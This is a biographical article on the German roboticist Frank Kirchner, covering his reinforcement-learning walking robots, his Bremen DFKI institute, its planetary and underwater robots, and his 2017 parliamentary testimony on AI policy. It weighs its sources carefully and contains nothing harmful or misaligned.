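# Frank Kirchner: his robots, his institute in Bremen and his views on AI

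## From Bonn to Boston: learning machines and an eight-legged robot, 1988 to 2002

Frank Kirchner (born 1963) is a German roboticist. He has held the chair of robotics at the University of Bremen since 2002, and he heads the Robotics Innovation Center there, a department of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He is best known for robots that work in places dangerous or closed to people, such as other planets, the deep sea or a disaster site. A factory robot can repeat movements that an engineer programmed in advance, because its surroundings stay the same. On loose sand or in a slippery pipe, nobody can predict everything that will happen to the robot, and the operator may have no radio link to correct it. This is the reason for the interest in robots that learn from their own experience, which Kirchner has pursued since the 1990s.

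According to DFKI's *Curriculum Vitae*, Kirchner studied business in Cologne for three years before he began studying computer science and neurobiology at the University of Bonn in 1988. He received his diploma in 1994 and his doctorate in 1999. Between the two degrees he worked at the GMD (Gesellschaft für Mathematik und Datenverarbeitung), the German national computing research centre in Sankt Augustin, first as a researcher and from 1996 as a project leader. In 1997 he took over a department for biomimetic robots, which copy mechanisms found in animals.

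The CV places that department in an institute of the Fraunhofer society, the applied-research organisation that later took over the GMD institute. The department probably still belonged to GMD in 1997, since Kirchner signed an article with a GMD address in April 1998, and *Robot navigation in pipe networks* (2003) gives GMD as the applicant on a patent of his dated August 2000. The CV may use the later name for the earlier years, as Fraunhofer's archive does when it files Hertzberg and Kirchner (1996), *Landmark-Based Autonomous Navigation in Sewerage Pipes*, under a Fraunhofer institute. The exact date of the change is unclear.

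Sources also disagree about the dates of Kirchner's time in Boston. According to his CV, he joined Northeastern University in 1998 as a senior scientist to set up a branch of his German institute, and became a tenure-track assistant professor in 1999. The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences and Humanities, of which he is a member, states in *Prof. Dr. rer. nat. Frank Kirchner* (2015) that he was 35 when he was offered the assistant professorship, which fits 1998 or 1999. The Stardust project website gives September 2001 instead. The earlier date is more likely, though 2001 could mark a later step in the same appointment. The CV also mentions joint projects with MIT, and an MIT thesis, *Biologically-Plausible Six-Legged Running*, thanks Kirchner in its acknowledgments.

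### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. In his lecture slides Kirchner, in *Robotik & Künstliche Intelligenz*, puts the whole "robot problem" in these terms. The robot perceives a state *s*, takes an action *a* and receives a reward *r*, which is just a number. The long-run value of taking action *a* in state *s* is

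Q(s, a) = E[ r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + … ]

where E stands for the expected value and γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. A robot with the right Q for every state and action would need no further plan. It could pick the action with the highest value each time.

Nobody knows these values at the start, and Q-learning is a way to estimate them. The robot keeps a table of guesses, often all zero, and corrects one entry after every action:

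new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − old Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the state the robot ends up in, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate, the share of the error that the robot corrects at each update. Suppose the old estimate is 0, the reward is 1, the best estimate in the next state is 2, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. From this experience, the robot calculates a value of 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8. The old estimate was 2.8 too low, and the robot corrects half of that error, so the new estimate is 1.4. If the same thing keeps happening, the estimate rises to 2.1, then to 2.45, and gradually approaches 2.8.

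The term for the next state passes value from later actions back to earlier ones. Lifting a leg doesn't move the body and may earn no reward, but its estimated value still rises if a rewarded step regularly follows.

### Six legs and the dissertation

The problem with a walking robot is the size of the table. Suppose a robot has six legs with two motors each, and that each motor, in a very coarse simplification, has five positions and can move forward, move back or hold still. The twelve motors together have about 244 million combinations of positions, with some 531,000 possible combined actions in each. The table then has roughly 130 trillion entries, and the robot has to visit an entry physically, usually many times, before the estimate is useful. A single leg on the same assumptions needs only 225 entries. Once every leg can swing through the air and push against the ground (the stance),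 a second learner only has to decide which legs swing and which push. Six legs with two options each give 64 patterns and 64 possible commands, or 4,096 entries.

Kirchner argued for a hierarchy in his Bonn dissertation, *Hierarchical Q-Learning in complex robot control problems* (1999). Plain Q-learning treats controlling the robot as one large problem, while the hierarchical version splits it into small ones and uses the solutions at one level as the actions for the level above. The library keywords for the 149-page dissertation include "divide and conquer" and operant conditioning, the psychologist's term for learning through reward and punishment.

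Kirchner was still working towards his doctorate when he described such a scheme on a real machine in *Sir Arthur* (1998). Sir Arthur had 16 motors and six legs on three body segments, and the joints between the segments let it raise and turn its front end. Its electronics were divided in the same way as the learning. A small processor in each segment ran the legs, and a master controller in the middle segment sent commands to swing or stand.

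Sir Arthur learned in three stages. It first learned to move a single leg, with a reward that depended on the difference between the movement the leg had just made and a reference trajectory. It then had to coordinate all six legs so that three swung forward while the other three pushed, which was much harder. Kirchner reports long runs of failed trials, then the first signs of coordination, "though still wrong", and then more and more forward steps until the robot found the correct pattern. To speed this up, he used experience replay, which in his version stored successful sequences and biased later learning towards them. In the last stage, the robot used its walking skill to look for the brightest spot in its surroundings.

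The hierarchy worked, at least on this machine, but it is hard to say how well, since the article gives no number of trials, no success rate and no comparison with a hand-programmed gait. The designer had also supplied the shape of the step through the reference trajectory, so the robot's own discovery was the coordination. (A journal paper from the same year, which the bibliography *Frank Kirchner* lists as "Q-learning of complex behaviours on a six-legged walking machine", has the same subject.) Kirchner nevertheless concluded that methods from artificial intelligence were at that time the only ones that anyone could apply successfully to robots with complicated bodies. His next walking robot does not fit that claim easily.

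### A toy truck in the sewer

Before Sir Arthur, Kirchner worked on a robot with a far simpler body. Kirchner (2020), in *AI-perspectives*, recalls that he and a colleague tried to make a robot find its own way through sewage pipes. He explains in a footnote, "We were young scientists and we needed the money." They sketched several sophisticated bodies, but in the end they screwed a laptop and a few sensors to a modified radio-controlled toy truck and relied on software to make up for the crude hardware.

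The colleague was Joachim Hertzberg, co-inventor on the patent. Kirchner remembers the work as taking place at the end of the 1990s, but he and Hertzberg had filed a European application by March 1996.

The patent *Autonomous mobile robot system*, available on Google Patents, explains why a city might want such a robot. Most German public sewers are pipes of 300 to 600 mm in diameter, too narrow for a person. Inspection crews used remote-controlled vehicles on a cable, and friction on the cable limited them to about 200 metres. The new robot had no cable. It was 38 cm long, ran on six wheels at up to 20 cm per second, and had battery power for about an hour. It had to carry its laptop on board because radio contact is unreliable from four metres under the street.

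At a junction the robot stopped and turned an ultrasound sensor through 180 degrees to measure distances. A three-layer neural network took 22 of these measurements, plus the readings of the tilt sensors, and chose among eight situations, such as a T-junction reached from the middle leg. Kirchner and Hertzberg trained the network on 80 scans. If its answer did not match the map, the robot backed into the pipe, drove up again and took another scan. In the tests, no wrong classifications remained after these retries. But the tests took place in a purpose-built network of about 80 metres of concrete pipe, and the training scans came from the same pipes, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work in an old sewer full of roots and sediment.

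Even a good classifier cannot tell one T-junction from another. The robot therefore kept a belief state, a list of probabilities for all the places where it might be. The test network had 21 positions, each defined by a shaft and the direction from which the robot had come. After every turn, the software shifted the probabilities according to where that turn should lead, allowing for turns that went wrong. After every scan, it multiplied the probability of each position by the chance of getting that scan result there, then rescaled the list to sum to 1.

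Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to position A, an L-junction, and 0.4 to position B, a T-junction, and the network then reports a T. If the network reports a T at 10% of L-junctions and 80% of T-junctions, multiplying gives 0.06 for A and 0.32 for B, which rescale to probabilities of 0.16 and 0.84. When no position was clearly the most probable, the robot scanned again. When an unexpected result kept recurring, the probability shifted to another position on the map, and the robot planned a new route from there.

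Kirchner says in the 2020 paper that others later developed this approach into what became known as probabilistic navigation. The textbook he cites did come later, in 2005, but the idea was already in print when he and Hertzberg used it. Their own patent cites a 1995 paper by Reid Simmons and Sven Koenig with "probabilistic robot navigation" in its title. As far as Kirchner and Hertzberg knew, no one had previously made a pipe robot that steered itself and had no cable.

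Kirchner wonders what would have happened if he and his colleagues had built one of the more complex bodies instead of the toy truck and kept the computing power for "higher aspects of cognition", though he does not quite regret their choice. This thought leads into his later theory of embodiment. They had also dreamed of a machine that would stay in the pipes for its whole working life and keep learning about them.

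### Scorpion

In Boston, with money from DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, Kirchner began working on robots for rough ground. This led to Scorpion, which was developed by a team. *Biomimetic walking robot SCORPION* (2002), by Klaassen, Linnemann, Dirk Spenneberg and Kirchner, presented its control system, and DFKI's *SCORPION* page lists Spenneberg as project leader. The robot weighed 10.5 kg, measured 60 by 40 by 30 cm and walked at up to 30 cm per second. Each of its eight legs had three motors, weighed 850 grams and could lift about eight times its own weight.

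The most detailed account of how the robot walked is in *Exploration of Planetary Terrains with a Legged Robot as a Scout Adjunct*, a Mars exploration proposal by Colombano, Kirchner and colleagues, written with NASA's Ames Research Center. The proposal describes a combination of two mechanisms from biology that at first seem incompatible.

One is the central pattern generator, a circuit in an animal or in software that produces a walking rhythm without step-by-step commands, even when no signals come in from the senses. In Scorpion, each leg had three software oscillators, one per joint, on a common clock. They produced smooth waves that controlled when each joint bent and stretched. A higher level had a few behaviours, such as "forward", "backward" and "sideways", which changed the size and frequency of the waves and set the timing between the legs. The team based that timing on data about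 how real scorpions coordinate their legs.

The robot could also combine behaviours. In one test, with the legs stepping at 1.3 cycles per second, the team switched on "forward", then added "sideways" at equal strength, and the robot walked diagonally without needing a separate program for it. When they turned "forward" off, the joint that swings the leg back and forth came to rest and the other two took over.

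Reflexes were the other mechanism. The rhythm alone would drive a leg against a rock again and again, so small watchdog programs compared each joint's sensor readings with fixed criteria and, when the criteria were met, replaced the rhythm with a stored response. Colombano and colleagues show an example from a walk through a bed of rocks. A leg hit an obstacle as it swung forward, the motor current rose, and the joint fell behind its intended angle. Together, these two signs triggered a reflex that raised the leg higher and carried it over the obstacle. In a sand bed, where the feet sank three to five centimetres, another reflex kept them from getting stuck.

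The engineers had designed the rhythm, taken the timing from animals and stored the reflexes in advance, so the robot learned none of them. It crossed sand, grass, concrete and rock piles, with obstacles as high as its own body. Two or three years earlier, Kirchner had called AI methods the only successful ones for such machines, but this mostly hand-built controller worked on a robot with one and a half times as many motors as Sir Arthur. Borrowing from biology seems to have been a quicker way to control many joints than learning.

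*Stability of Walking in a Multilegged Robot Suffering Leg Loss* (Spenneberg, McCullough and Kirchner, 2004), presented at a robotics conference in New Orleans, examines what happens when a leg fails. The design gives some reason to expect that the robot could keep walking, because each leg has its own oscillators and losing one leaves seven working controllers. The remaining legs would still have to keep the body balanced.

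NASA was interested in using Scorpion to explore Martian cliffs, where layers of rock record the planet's history but wheeled rovers cannot reach them. Colombano and colleagues wanted the robot to descend on a rope anchored to the K9 rover at Ames. NASA funded part of the work and had a copy of Scorpion at Ames for evaluation. In the proposal, descending a cliff and grasping objects are still future experiments. Yet Ebert (2005) wrote in *Scorpion robot could conquer worlds*, a news piece for Nature, that the robot "is able to descend steep cliffs", while Ames was still evaluating it. Slashdot's *Rare Desert Walking Robot*, citing Astrobiology Magazine, reported an even more ambitious plan for a solar-powered walk of 25 miles into the Mojave Desert and back, lasting two weeks without human help. The tests in the NASA proposal do not include this walk.

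In November 2015 the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy (BBAW) went further than any of them, crediting Kirchner with the most advanced walking robot of the day, one that follows the neural activity of scorpions, climbs over lunar craters, takes samples, scales a steep slope and reaches its goal even when individual legs fail. The published work describes the rough-terrain walking well, and the team did study leg loss. The claim about neural activity is inaccurate, since Klaassen and colleagues analysed how scorpions move, and the oscillators follow a general model found in many species. Sampling and steep slopes go beyond what the NASA proposal reports, but DFKI lists several later lunar-crater projects next to Scorpion, and the Academy may have had those in mind.

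"Most advanced" is the weakest claim. The published tests include no success rates, distances between failures or trials against other walking robots on the same ground. By 2015, the Scorpion project had also been over for ten years. Kirchner himself pointed his audience to a video of Atlas, the humanoid from the American company Boston Dynamics, under the slide heading "The robots we imagine".

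## Building the Bremen institute and its robots, 2002 to 2019

In 2002 Kirchner had to choose between staying in Boston and returning to Germany. Bernd Krieg-Brückner, a computer scientist at the University of Bremen, asked him to become the university's first professor of robotics. Kirchner says in *Artificial intelligence made in Bremen*, an article from the city's business development agency, WFB Bremen, that the chance to set up a robotics department was one of his main reasons for accepting. Krieg-Brückner's contacts at DFKI, which then had its research sites in Saarbrücken and Kaiserslautern, led to the idea of a DFKI laboratory in Bremen. "Initially, I thought it was crazy," Kirchner recalls. The laboratory opened in February 2006 with two employees, and he lost sleep over whether it could pay the rent.

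The laboratory began as an affiliated institute of the university, according to the press release *Labor für Unterwasser- und Weltraumroboter eröffnet in Bremen* from the federal research ministry (BMBF). An evaluation after two years would determine whether it became a regular DFKI site in 2008. The state of Bremen alone paid the basic costs for 2006 and 2007, and the ministry promised €1.3 million a year in project money from 2008.

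This timetable helps explain why sources disagree about the dates. According to Kirchner's CV at DFKI and his BBAW biography, he took charge of a newly founded laboratory in 2005, which probably refers to his appointment shortly before the opening. The CV dates the inauguration of the full site to February 2008, when the two years were up, but DFKI's *About Us* and WFB Bremen give 2009. Perhaps the site opened on schedule and gained formal status within DFKI a year later.

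Bremen grew into DFKI's second-largest site. WFB Bremen put the staff at over 200 around DFKI's thirtieth anniversary in 2018. The RIC has about 140 employees, and the site also houses a department for cyber-physical systems under Rolf Drechsler. In 2011 the RIC opened a branch in Osnabrück to work on farm robots. Joachim Hertzberg, Kirchner's partner from the sewer project, headed the branch, which became part of a separate DFKI laboratory in 2019.

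About 75% of the money came from public funds and 25% from industry. The space hall, which is 24 metres long and has an artificial crater landscape, was built a year after the site gained full status. The space company Astrium (a DFKI shareholder), the Bremen development agency and DFKI split the cost of around €600,000 equally. A maritime hall with saltwater pools and a pressure chamber followed in 2014.

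Because research was paid for this way, Kirchner could offer staff only temporary contracts tied to projects, while industry paid better. DFKI is also not allowed to make a profit from its results. Kirchner therefore planned an employee-owned company that would turn the research into products.

Kirchner also kept his university group, which has about 20 employees. In the University of Bremen's *Professor Frank Kirchner receives honorary doctorate from Centro Universitário SENAI CIMATEC Brazil*, he assigns teaching and basic research to his university role, and applied research and industrial innovation to his DFKI role. In practice the two roles overlap. The two groups share research projects and a teaching curriculum, and DFKI's *Robotics Group* lists the same fields of application for the university group as for the RIC, from space to rehabilitation.

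### Robots for craters and deserts

Scorpion had shown that a robot with many legs could cross rough ground, and the next problem was steep ground. Craters on the Moon interest scientists, but their walls are too steep for ordinary rovers. In *A Free-Climbing Robot for Steep Crater Terrain*, Spenneberg and Kirchner (2008) proposed SpaceClimber, a walking robot for irregular slopes of up to 80% (about 39 degrees).

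The engineers used evolutionary optimisation to help choose the shape of SpaceClimber's body. In this method, a program scores many candidate designs in a simulation, keeps the better ones, varies them at random and scores the next generation. Engineers can compare many body shapes this way before they build one, although the result depends on how accurate the simulation is. *Development of the six-legged walking and climbing robot SpaceClimber* (Bartsch, Birnschein and colleagues, 2012) describes this process and the resulting robot. It also describes "attempts to optimize the behavior of the robot" with machine learning. Learning had thus returned to Kirchner's walking robots, but as a way to improve a controller that engineers had designed.

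SpaceClimber's planned mission was to climb into a crater and collect or analyse samples. The team tested the robot on an artificial slope, which they made as realistic as they could. The 80% figure was the goal at the start of the project, not a test result. An indoor slope cannot reproduce lunar gravity, which is a sixth of the Earth's and changes the load on the legs and the grip of the feet.

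Legs are useful among rocks, but on flat ground wheels are faster and need less energy. The rover SherpaTT has both. It weighs about 150 kg and stands on four legs, each ending in a driven and steered wheel. Each leg has five motorised joints, counting the steering and the wheel. An arm with six joints sits on a tower in the middle of the body.

On uneven ground, a rigid vehicle with four wheels can leave one wheel hanging in the air while the others carry its load. If SherpaTT's weight is spread equally, each wheel presses on the ground with about 370 newtons. A sensor at each wheel measures this force. When a wheel rolls into a dip, the force drops and the controller lowers the wheel until it carries its share again. The controller also uses the body's measured tilt to keep the body level. In their first experiments, Cordes and Babu (2016, *SherpaTT*) found that this active adaptation significantly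 improved both wheel-force control and body stability.

In October and November 2016, a DFKI team took SherpaTT to the desert near Hanksville in Utah for four weeks to rehearse bringing soil back from Mars. The German space agency paid for the trial with federal money. *Field Testing of a Cooperative Multi-Robot Sample Return Mission*, by Sonsalla, Cordes and colleagues, describes the trial. SherpaTT would collect the soil, and a smaller rover, Coyote III, would carry the containers to an imaginary return rocket. Coyote III weighs about 15 kg and runs on four wheels that work partly like legs. The containers were 15 cm cubes with standard latches, so that both robots could handle them.

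The operators sat in Bremen, 8,300 km away, with no direct knowledge of the terrain. Their satellite link carried at most 464 kilobits per second, so a one-megabyte photo took at least 17 seconds to transmit, and the software had to handle round-trip delays of up to 22 seconds. These limits would have made steering by live video very difficult.

The operators chose waypoints and the robots drove to them on their own. Each robot scanned its surroundings with a laser and shared the measurements with the other, so both could work from the same map. From this map, each robot calculated where its own wheels could go, planned a path and revised it when new measurements came in. This method assumes that little in the surroundings moves, which is reasonable in a desert but less so on a busy street.

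To control SherpaTT's arm, an operator in Bremen wore an exoskeleton, a motorised frame around the upper body. The robot's arm copied the operator's hand movements on a larger scale, and the frame passed forces back at a tenth of their strength. When a person in Utah pushed and twisted the robot's arm, the operator could feel it. Sonsalla and colleagues conclude that the test supports the use of exoskeletons in space exploration. This is plausible for an operator in orbit or at a nearby base. But a radio signal takes between about 3 and 22 minutes each way between Earth and Mars, far too long for an operator on Earth to guide the arm by touch.

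SherpaTT climbed and descended an 18-metre test slope of loose soil and thin crust that was up to 28 degrees steep. The team tried Coyote III on slopes of up to 52 degrees, and it managed up to 42 degrees on crusted soil and 32 on bedrock. The 42-degree slope, a 90% gradient, was steeper than SpaceClimber's original goal. The ground and the robots were too different for a fair comparison, but the result suggests that legs are not always necessary on steep ground. Coyote III also got over vertical walls and overhangs on a tether, much as NASA had imagined for Scorpion, though a person had to handle the tether.

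In the run controlled from Bremen, the robots performed only part of the sample-return mission. SherpaTT drove to its sampling point, where an operator moved its arm as if to collect soil. Coyote III went scouting, met SherpaTT and drove back to its starting point. The robots did not collect soil or hand over a container, though they had done both in earlier tests. The trial is therefore stronger evidence that the individual steps worked than that the whole mission would work, because errors can build up from one step to the next, for example when a rover stops slightly too far away for a handover.

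Other European groups later used SherpaTT as a test vehicle. Space Daily's *Self-driving rovers tested in Mars-like Morocco* (2018) reports on a two-week trial in the Sahara in which more than 40 engineers tested navigation systems on three rovers at up to five sites. For a later project, SherpaTT had to cover a long distance on its own and react to unexpected events. The team had planned this trial for Fuerteventura but moved it to a sand pit near Wulsbüttel in northern Germany because of the pandemic. By 2019 neither SpaceClimber nor the two rovers had flown in space.

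### Brazil and the underwater robots

The Brazilian Institute of Robotics in Salvador da Bahia was modelled on DFKI. It belongs to SENAI, Brazil's national service for industrial apprenticeship, and gets its funding from SENAI CIMATEC, a technology campus in the same city. According to DFKI's *Partner institutes*, it opened in October 2013. BBAW and the biography *Frank Kirchner* give 2012 and name the Brazilian government as the founder. The later date is more likely, since SENAI CIMATEC's *About* also gives 2013 and says the institute was founded jointly with DFKI and the University of Bremen. The 2012 date may refer to the decision to set it up.

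As scientific director, Kirchner guided the institute's scientific and technical work. It is unclear how long he held the post. BBAW wrote in November 2015 that he had led the institute while it was being set up, which suggests his term had ended, but DFKI still listed him as director in July 2024. By then the institute had a new name, the robotics & autonomous system competence center.

Its first big task was FlatFish, an underwater robot for inspecting oil and gas installations. Operators usually inspect these with divers or remote-controlled vehicles, which need a support ship. Marine Technology News put the cost of such a ship at roughly $100,000 to $200,000 a day. BG Brasil, which became a subsidiary of Shell, wanted a robot that could stay on the seabed and inspect equipment whenever necessary. Kirchner and Hertzberg had once imagined a similar robot for sewers.

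FlatFish can hover in front of a structure while its cameras and acoustic sensors record a detailed 3D model. Its software plans the route and adjusts it during the dive. An operator can queue an inspection to start immediately or at a set time. A docking station is meant to let the robot stay underwater between dives. JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, reports that DFKI provided the mechanical and electrical design and assembled the vehicle. Eighteen full-time researchers worked on the project in Salvador. The partners built two identical vehicles so that the teams in Germany and Brazil could develop software at the same time.

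The first demonstration of FlatFish took place in the Bremen maritime hall, in June 2014 according to Marine Technology Magazine (2016), and sea trials off Bahia followed. The magazine also reported that the robot's images would let an operator see a very small dent. A better test of the images would be to have FlatFish inspect a structure with known damage and count how much of it operators find. The claim that FlatFish was the only vehicle able to stay on the seabed and carry out such inspections was premature, because the same article says that a new prototype of the docking station had yet to finish its tests.

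FlatFish came closer to regular use than the space robots. In December 2018, SENAI CIMATEC and the offshore contractor Saipem do Brasil signed a contract with Shell Brasil to develop the prototype into a commercial product.

The Bremen institute had other underwater projects. *CSurvey* (Albiez, Duda and colleagues, 2015), which Kirchner co-authored, describes a separate optical inspection head for underwater vehicles. The robot Leng was meant for the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. DFKI gives the dates of the Europa-Explorer project as 2012 to 2016.

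### Kirchner's share of the work, and his honours

The author lists give some idea of what Kirchner designed and what he directed. He and Spenneberg wrote the early SpaceClimber proposal, but Sebastian Bartsch is first author of the main paper on the finished robot and wrote his dissertation about it under Kirchner's supervision. Florian Cordes and Ajish Babu wrote the first paper on SherpaTT's hardware by themselves. Kirchner was second author, between Cordes and Babu, on *Design and field testing of a rover with an actively articulated suspension* (2019). The Utah paper has nine authors and Kirchner is not one of them, though its references list earlier work he co-wrote on Coyote III and on the latches that connect the robots.

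*FlatFish* (Albiez, Joyeux and colleagues, 2015), on the robot of the same name, lists 17 German and Brazilian authors, with Kirchner last, where engineers often put the head of the group. Author lists don't fully show who had which idea, but they suggest that in Bremen he mostly set directions, found money and supervised, while others did most of the detailed design. His CV lists 65 doctoral theses he supervised between 2006 and 2023, of which 38 were finished.

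The Berlin-Brandenburg Academy made Kirchner a full member in 2015. Its biography of him says his work changed how engineers worldwide control complex walking machines, but names no group that changed its methods because of him. On 31 July 2017 he received an honorary doctorate from SENAI CIMATEC's university, the first it had awarded. The selection committee honoured the partnership with DFKI and especially the founding of the Brazilian institute. Its members included Rosane Zagatti, the Shell technology manager who had earlier spoken for the FlatFish project at BG, so the award came partly from people he had worked with. In November 2018, Tsinghua University in Beijing appointed him a research fellow.

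## Advice to parliament and government on AI, 2017 to 2022

On 22 March 2017, the digital affairs committee of the Bundestag, the German parliament, held a public hearing on artificial intelligence and robotics. Kirchner spoke first. The other three witnesses were Fabian Westerheide, an investor who represented the German start-up association; Enno Park, who founded the association Cyborgs e.V. and hears with a cochlear implant; and Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions. Kirchner (2017) had answered the committee's 17 questions in writing five days earlier, in *Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“*. The verbatim record, the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 85. Sitzung* (2017), shows that he softened some of these answers when members questioned him.

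### Superintelligence, schools and work

Gerold Reichenbach, a Social Democrat, asked whether AI could make people less intelligent, much as cars have made them walk less. Kirchner thought this was a real danger. He said he was not afraid of superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human, and neither was any student who had completed the first two or three lectures, because by then they could see that there was not much to expect. He was more worried that Germany was neglecting the education of the children and adults who would have to live with digital technology.

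At the end of the hearing he gave a theoretical reason. A problem is Turing-computable if the simple idealised machine Alan Turing described in 1936 can solve it by following fixed steps. Kirchner argued that people can automate only what is computable in this sense, and that nothing the witnesses had discussed, including people themselves, was computable. He therefore equated the existence of a superintelligence with humans being nothing but machines. Yet he agreed with Park that no law of nature rules out a superintelligence, and said it was just too far away to deal with now.

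This argument is weak. A chess program beats people without working as they do, so a superintelligence would not show that humans are machines. Even if humans are machines, it doesn't follow that anyone can build a better one. AlgorithmWatch's *Antworten auf den Fragenkatalog für das Fachgespräch zum Thema „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2017) also draws on Turing to distinguish human from artificial intelligence. Turing and Alonzo Church proved that no algorithm can decide for every formula of first-order logic whether it is valid, but people have no general method for this either.

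Westerheide took superintelligence more seriously. He expected an intelligence quite unlike ours and thought the subject would become relevant within five to ten years. Park called superintelligence a matter of belief and wanted a public agency to watch for early signs of it, so that parliament could leave the subject alone until any appeared.

Westerheide's timing has held up better than Kirchner's low expectations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, rates them by the length of the tasks they complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. On software tasks, this length has doubled repeatedly, growing from minutes to hours within a few years. This progress is far more than "not much", though it is not superintelligence and is weak evidence about robots. It came from neural networks, which Kirchner had described to the committee as very simplified models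 of nerve cells. He was speaking in 2017 and may see the matter differently today.

His forecast for robots was more optimistic. He said batteries, sensors, motors and chips had improved so much that intelligent robots would be part of people's lives in five years, or ten at most, depending on the field. The ten years end in March 2027. Mercedes-Benz and other car makers have tested humanoid robots in their factories, but factories are far more orderly than homes or streets. Driverless taxis fit the forecast better, since they carry paying passengers in several American cities. Kirchner was about right for some fields and too early for general-purpose robots, though he never promised those for the home. He told the committee that the care robot was still science fiction and a long way off.

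Personally, he was most concerned about the future of work. He expected AI to arrive gradually, giving society time to prepare for the people it might push out of their jobs. In his written answers he predicted that banks and insurers would automate much of their work, and that new production methods would move manufacturing out of large factories and back into small workshops. He expected the working world to become more like that of an earlier era. He gave no figures or dates for any of this. When Park proposed a state allowance for adults who want to study, modelled on parental allowance, Kirchner backed his call for education "a hundred per cent" but did not comment on the allowance itself.

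### Law, liability and politics

When asked where AI needed legislation, Kirchner wrote that he did not believe in legislation here. He compared regulating a technology in one region to trying to stop water from running downhill. To limit misuse, he relied on a society's ethics, which people acquire mainly through their upbringing and schooling, though he admitted that this was the longer and harder way.

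He was less sweeping in the hearing, where he said that lawmakers had to prevent misuse and that this also required regulation. For computer security, he wanted laws that ban running any system below a fixed level of protection, as with nuclear power plants. Perhaps he wanted states to regulate the uses of AI but not its development, though he did not draw this distinction. His spoken answers are probably the better guide to his view because they dealt with concrete cases.

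They are also easier to defend. Ethics gives little protection against people who don't share it, and Konstantin von Notz of the Greens pointed out in the hearing that some people don't make ethical decisions. Regional law is also less hopeless than Kirchner's comparison suggests, because the EU's AI Act of 2024 also binds foreign companies that sell their systems in the EU. How much misuse it will prevent is still unclear.

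The other witnesses did not want broad legislation at once either, but for different reasons. Spielkamp wanted research first. His example was software that predicts where crimes will happen. If the police send more patrols to a district, they record more offences there, and the software uses those records to direct still more patrols to it. This harms the whole district, and neither data protection nor anti-discrimination law covers that kind of harm. Spielkamp therefore doubted that anyone yet knew what to regulate, whereas Kirchner, in his written answer, questioned whether laws work at all. AlgorithmWatch did want legislation for medical and military uses that could injure people.

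Park proposed a European agency that would sort AI applications into categories and recommend rules for each, because an insurer's scoring program and an intelligent prosthesis have little in common. Westerheide wanted the state to fund AI instead of regulating it, and suggested a European investment fund of €50 billion.

Kirchner asked for a legal framework for liability. If a self-driving car causes damage, he said, the law could hold the manufacturer or the owner liable, or even treat the car as a legal person, but he didn't choose between these options. He expected AI to enter daily life step by step, as cars once did, so he thought lawmakers should begin with pragmatic solutions and adapt them as the technology developed.

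Spielkamp described a case that tests this approach. Near Aschaffenburg, a driver had a stroke or something similar, and the lane-keeping system steered the car on into the next town, where it ran over a woman and her child. Spielkamp thought lawmakers could find a way to compensate victims, but nobody knew who, if anyone, was criminally responsible. Kirchner's gradual approach suits compensation, because an insurer can pay under provisional rules that parliament can improve later. It is less suitable for criminal law, which has to define an offence before anyone commits it.

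Politics was the one area from which Kirchner wanted to exclude AI. Democracy means that people govern themselves, he wrote, and technology must not take this over. He added that no AI system of the day could replace a human expert, and that it would be dangerous to let anyone persuade us otherwise. AlgorithmWatch saw no reason to keep data analysis out of politics, since politicians already rely on complex forecasts, for example when deciding whether to clear a campsite before a storm. The two views are compatible as long as the forecast only informs the decision.

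Westerheide would keep AI out of matters of life and death. Park would exclude almost nothing, and suggested running an AI judge alongside human judges for ten years and comparing the verdicts. Von Notz, thinking mainly of the military, asked whether machines should be allowed to fight people. Kirchner did not call for a ban. Earlier in the hearing he had said that a machine has no intentions or ethics, and that people always decide whether to program a military system to kill. That statement holds people responsible for such weapons but doesn't address whether they should be built.

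He also complained that Germany had no national strategy for robotics and AI, while Britain, France, Japan and the United States had had one for years. He ranked German research among the top three in the world but thought other nations were catching up. Westerheide, who also counted funding and start-ups, put the country fourth. Kirchner wanted research and industry to work together in clusters, with test facilities that no single professor could afford. His own institute, which got most of its money from public funds, stood to gain from this. The federal government adopted an AI strategy in November 2018.

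### Robots in fires and under the sea

In 2017 the federal research ministry also set up the Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of about 200 AI specialists. Kirchner and Jürgen Beyerer, of the Fraunhofer institute IOSB and the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, led its working group on hostile environments. Most members came from research institutes, but a fire-service institute in Dortmund and a nuclear emergency service also took part. The group published its proposals in May 2019 in *Lernende Systeme in lebensfeindlichen Umgebungen*.

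The group described two scenarios that it thought would become feasible between about 2023 and 2025. In one, a robot lives in a dock on the seabed and inspects the foundations of an offshore wind turbine. It navigates by pipelines and other known structures, and requests a specialised robot for repairs it can't make itself. When its propulsion fails, two other robots carry it back. Between missions, its software uses the collected data to improve the robot's behaviour. The Bremen institute's FlatFish was already meant to do the inspections, but the repairs and continual learning went well beyond it.

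The other scenario begins with an explosion and fire in a chemical plant. Drones map the site, measure pollutants and air currents, and send the incident commander a forecast of where the gas will spread. Ground robots scout safe routes and monitor the rescuers' physical condition. Later, robots may spend years cleaning the soil, measuring the remaining contamination and learning from the results, while people set the goals.

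To achieve this, the group wanted shared test sites where robots could collect data over long periods, common data pools, technical standards and well-funded prize competitions. It also asked public authorities to loosen their purchasing rules, since they are often the only buyers of rescue equipment. Several of these proposals would have brought money to the members' own institutes, though robots that have to learn over months do need long-term test sites.

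The group also listed legal gaps. It said that an unmanned vehicle in international waters belongs to whoever finds it, which is a problem for anyone who keeps a robot on the seabed.

The members considered only civilian uses, but they knew that others could misuse the robots. To keep civilian robots out of war zones, they proposed geofencing, which stops a machine from working outside a permitted area. They also wanted software that enforces rules during a mission, and admitted that neither measure would be completely secure. They wanted regulation to back up these measures, which gave law a larger role than Kirchner had given it in his written answers of 2017.

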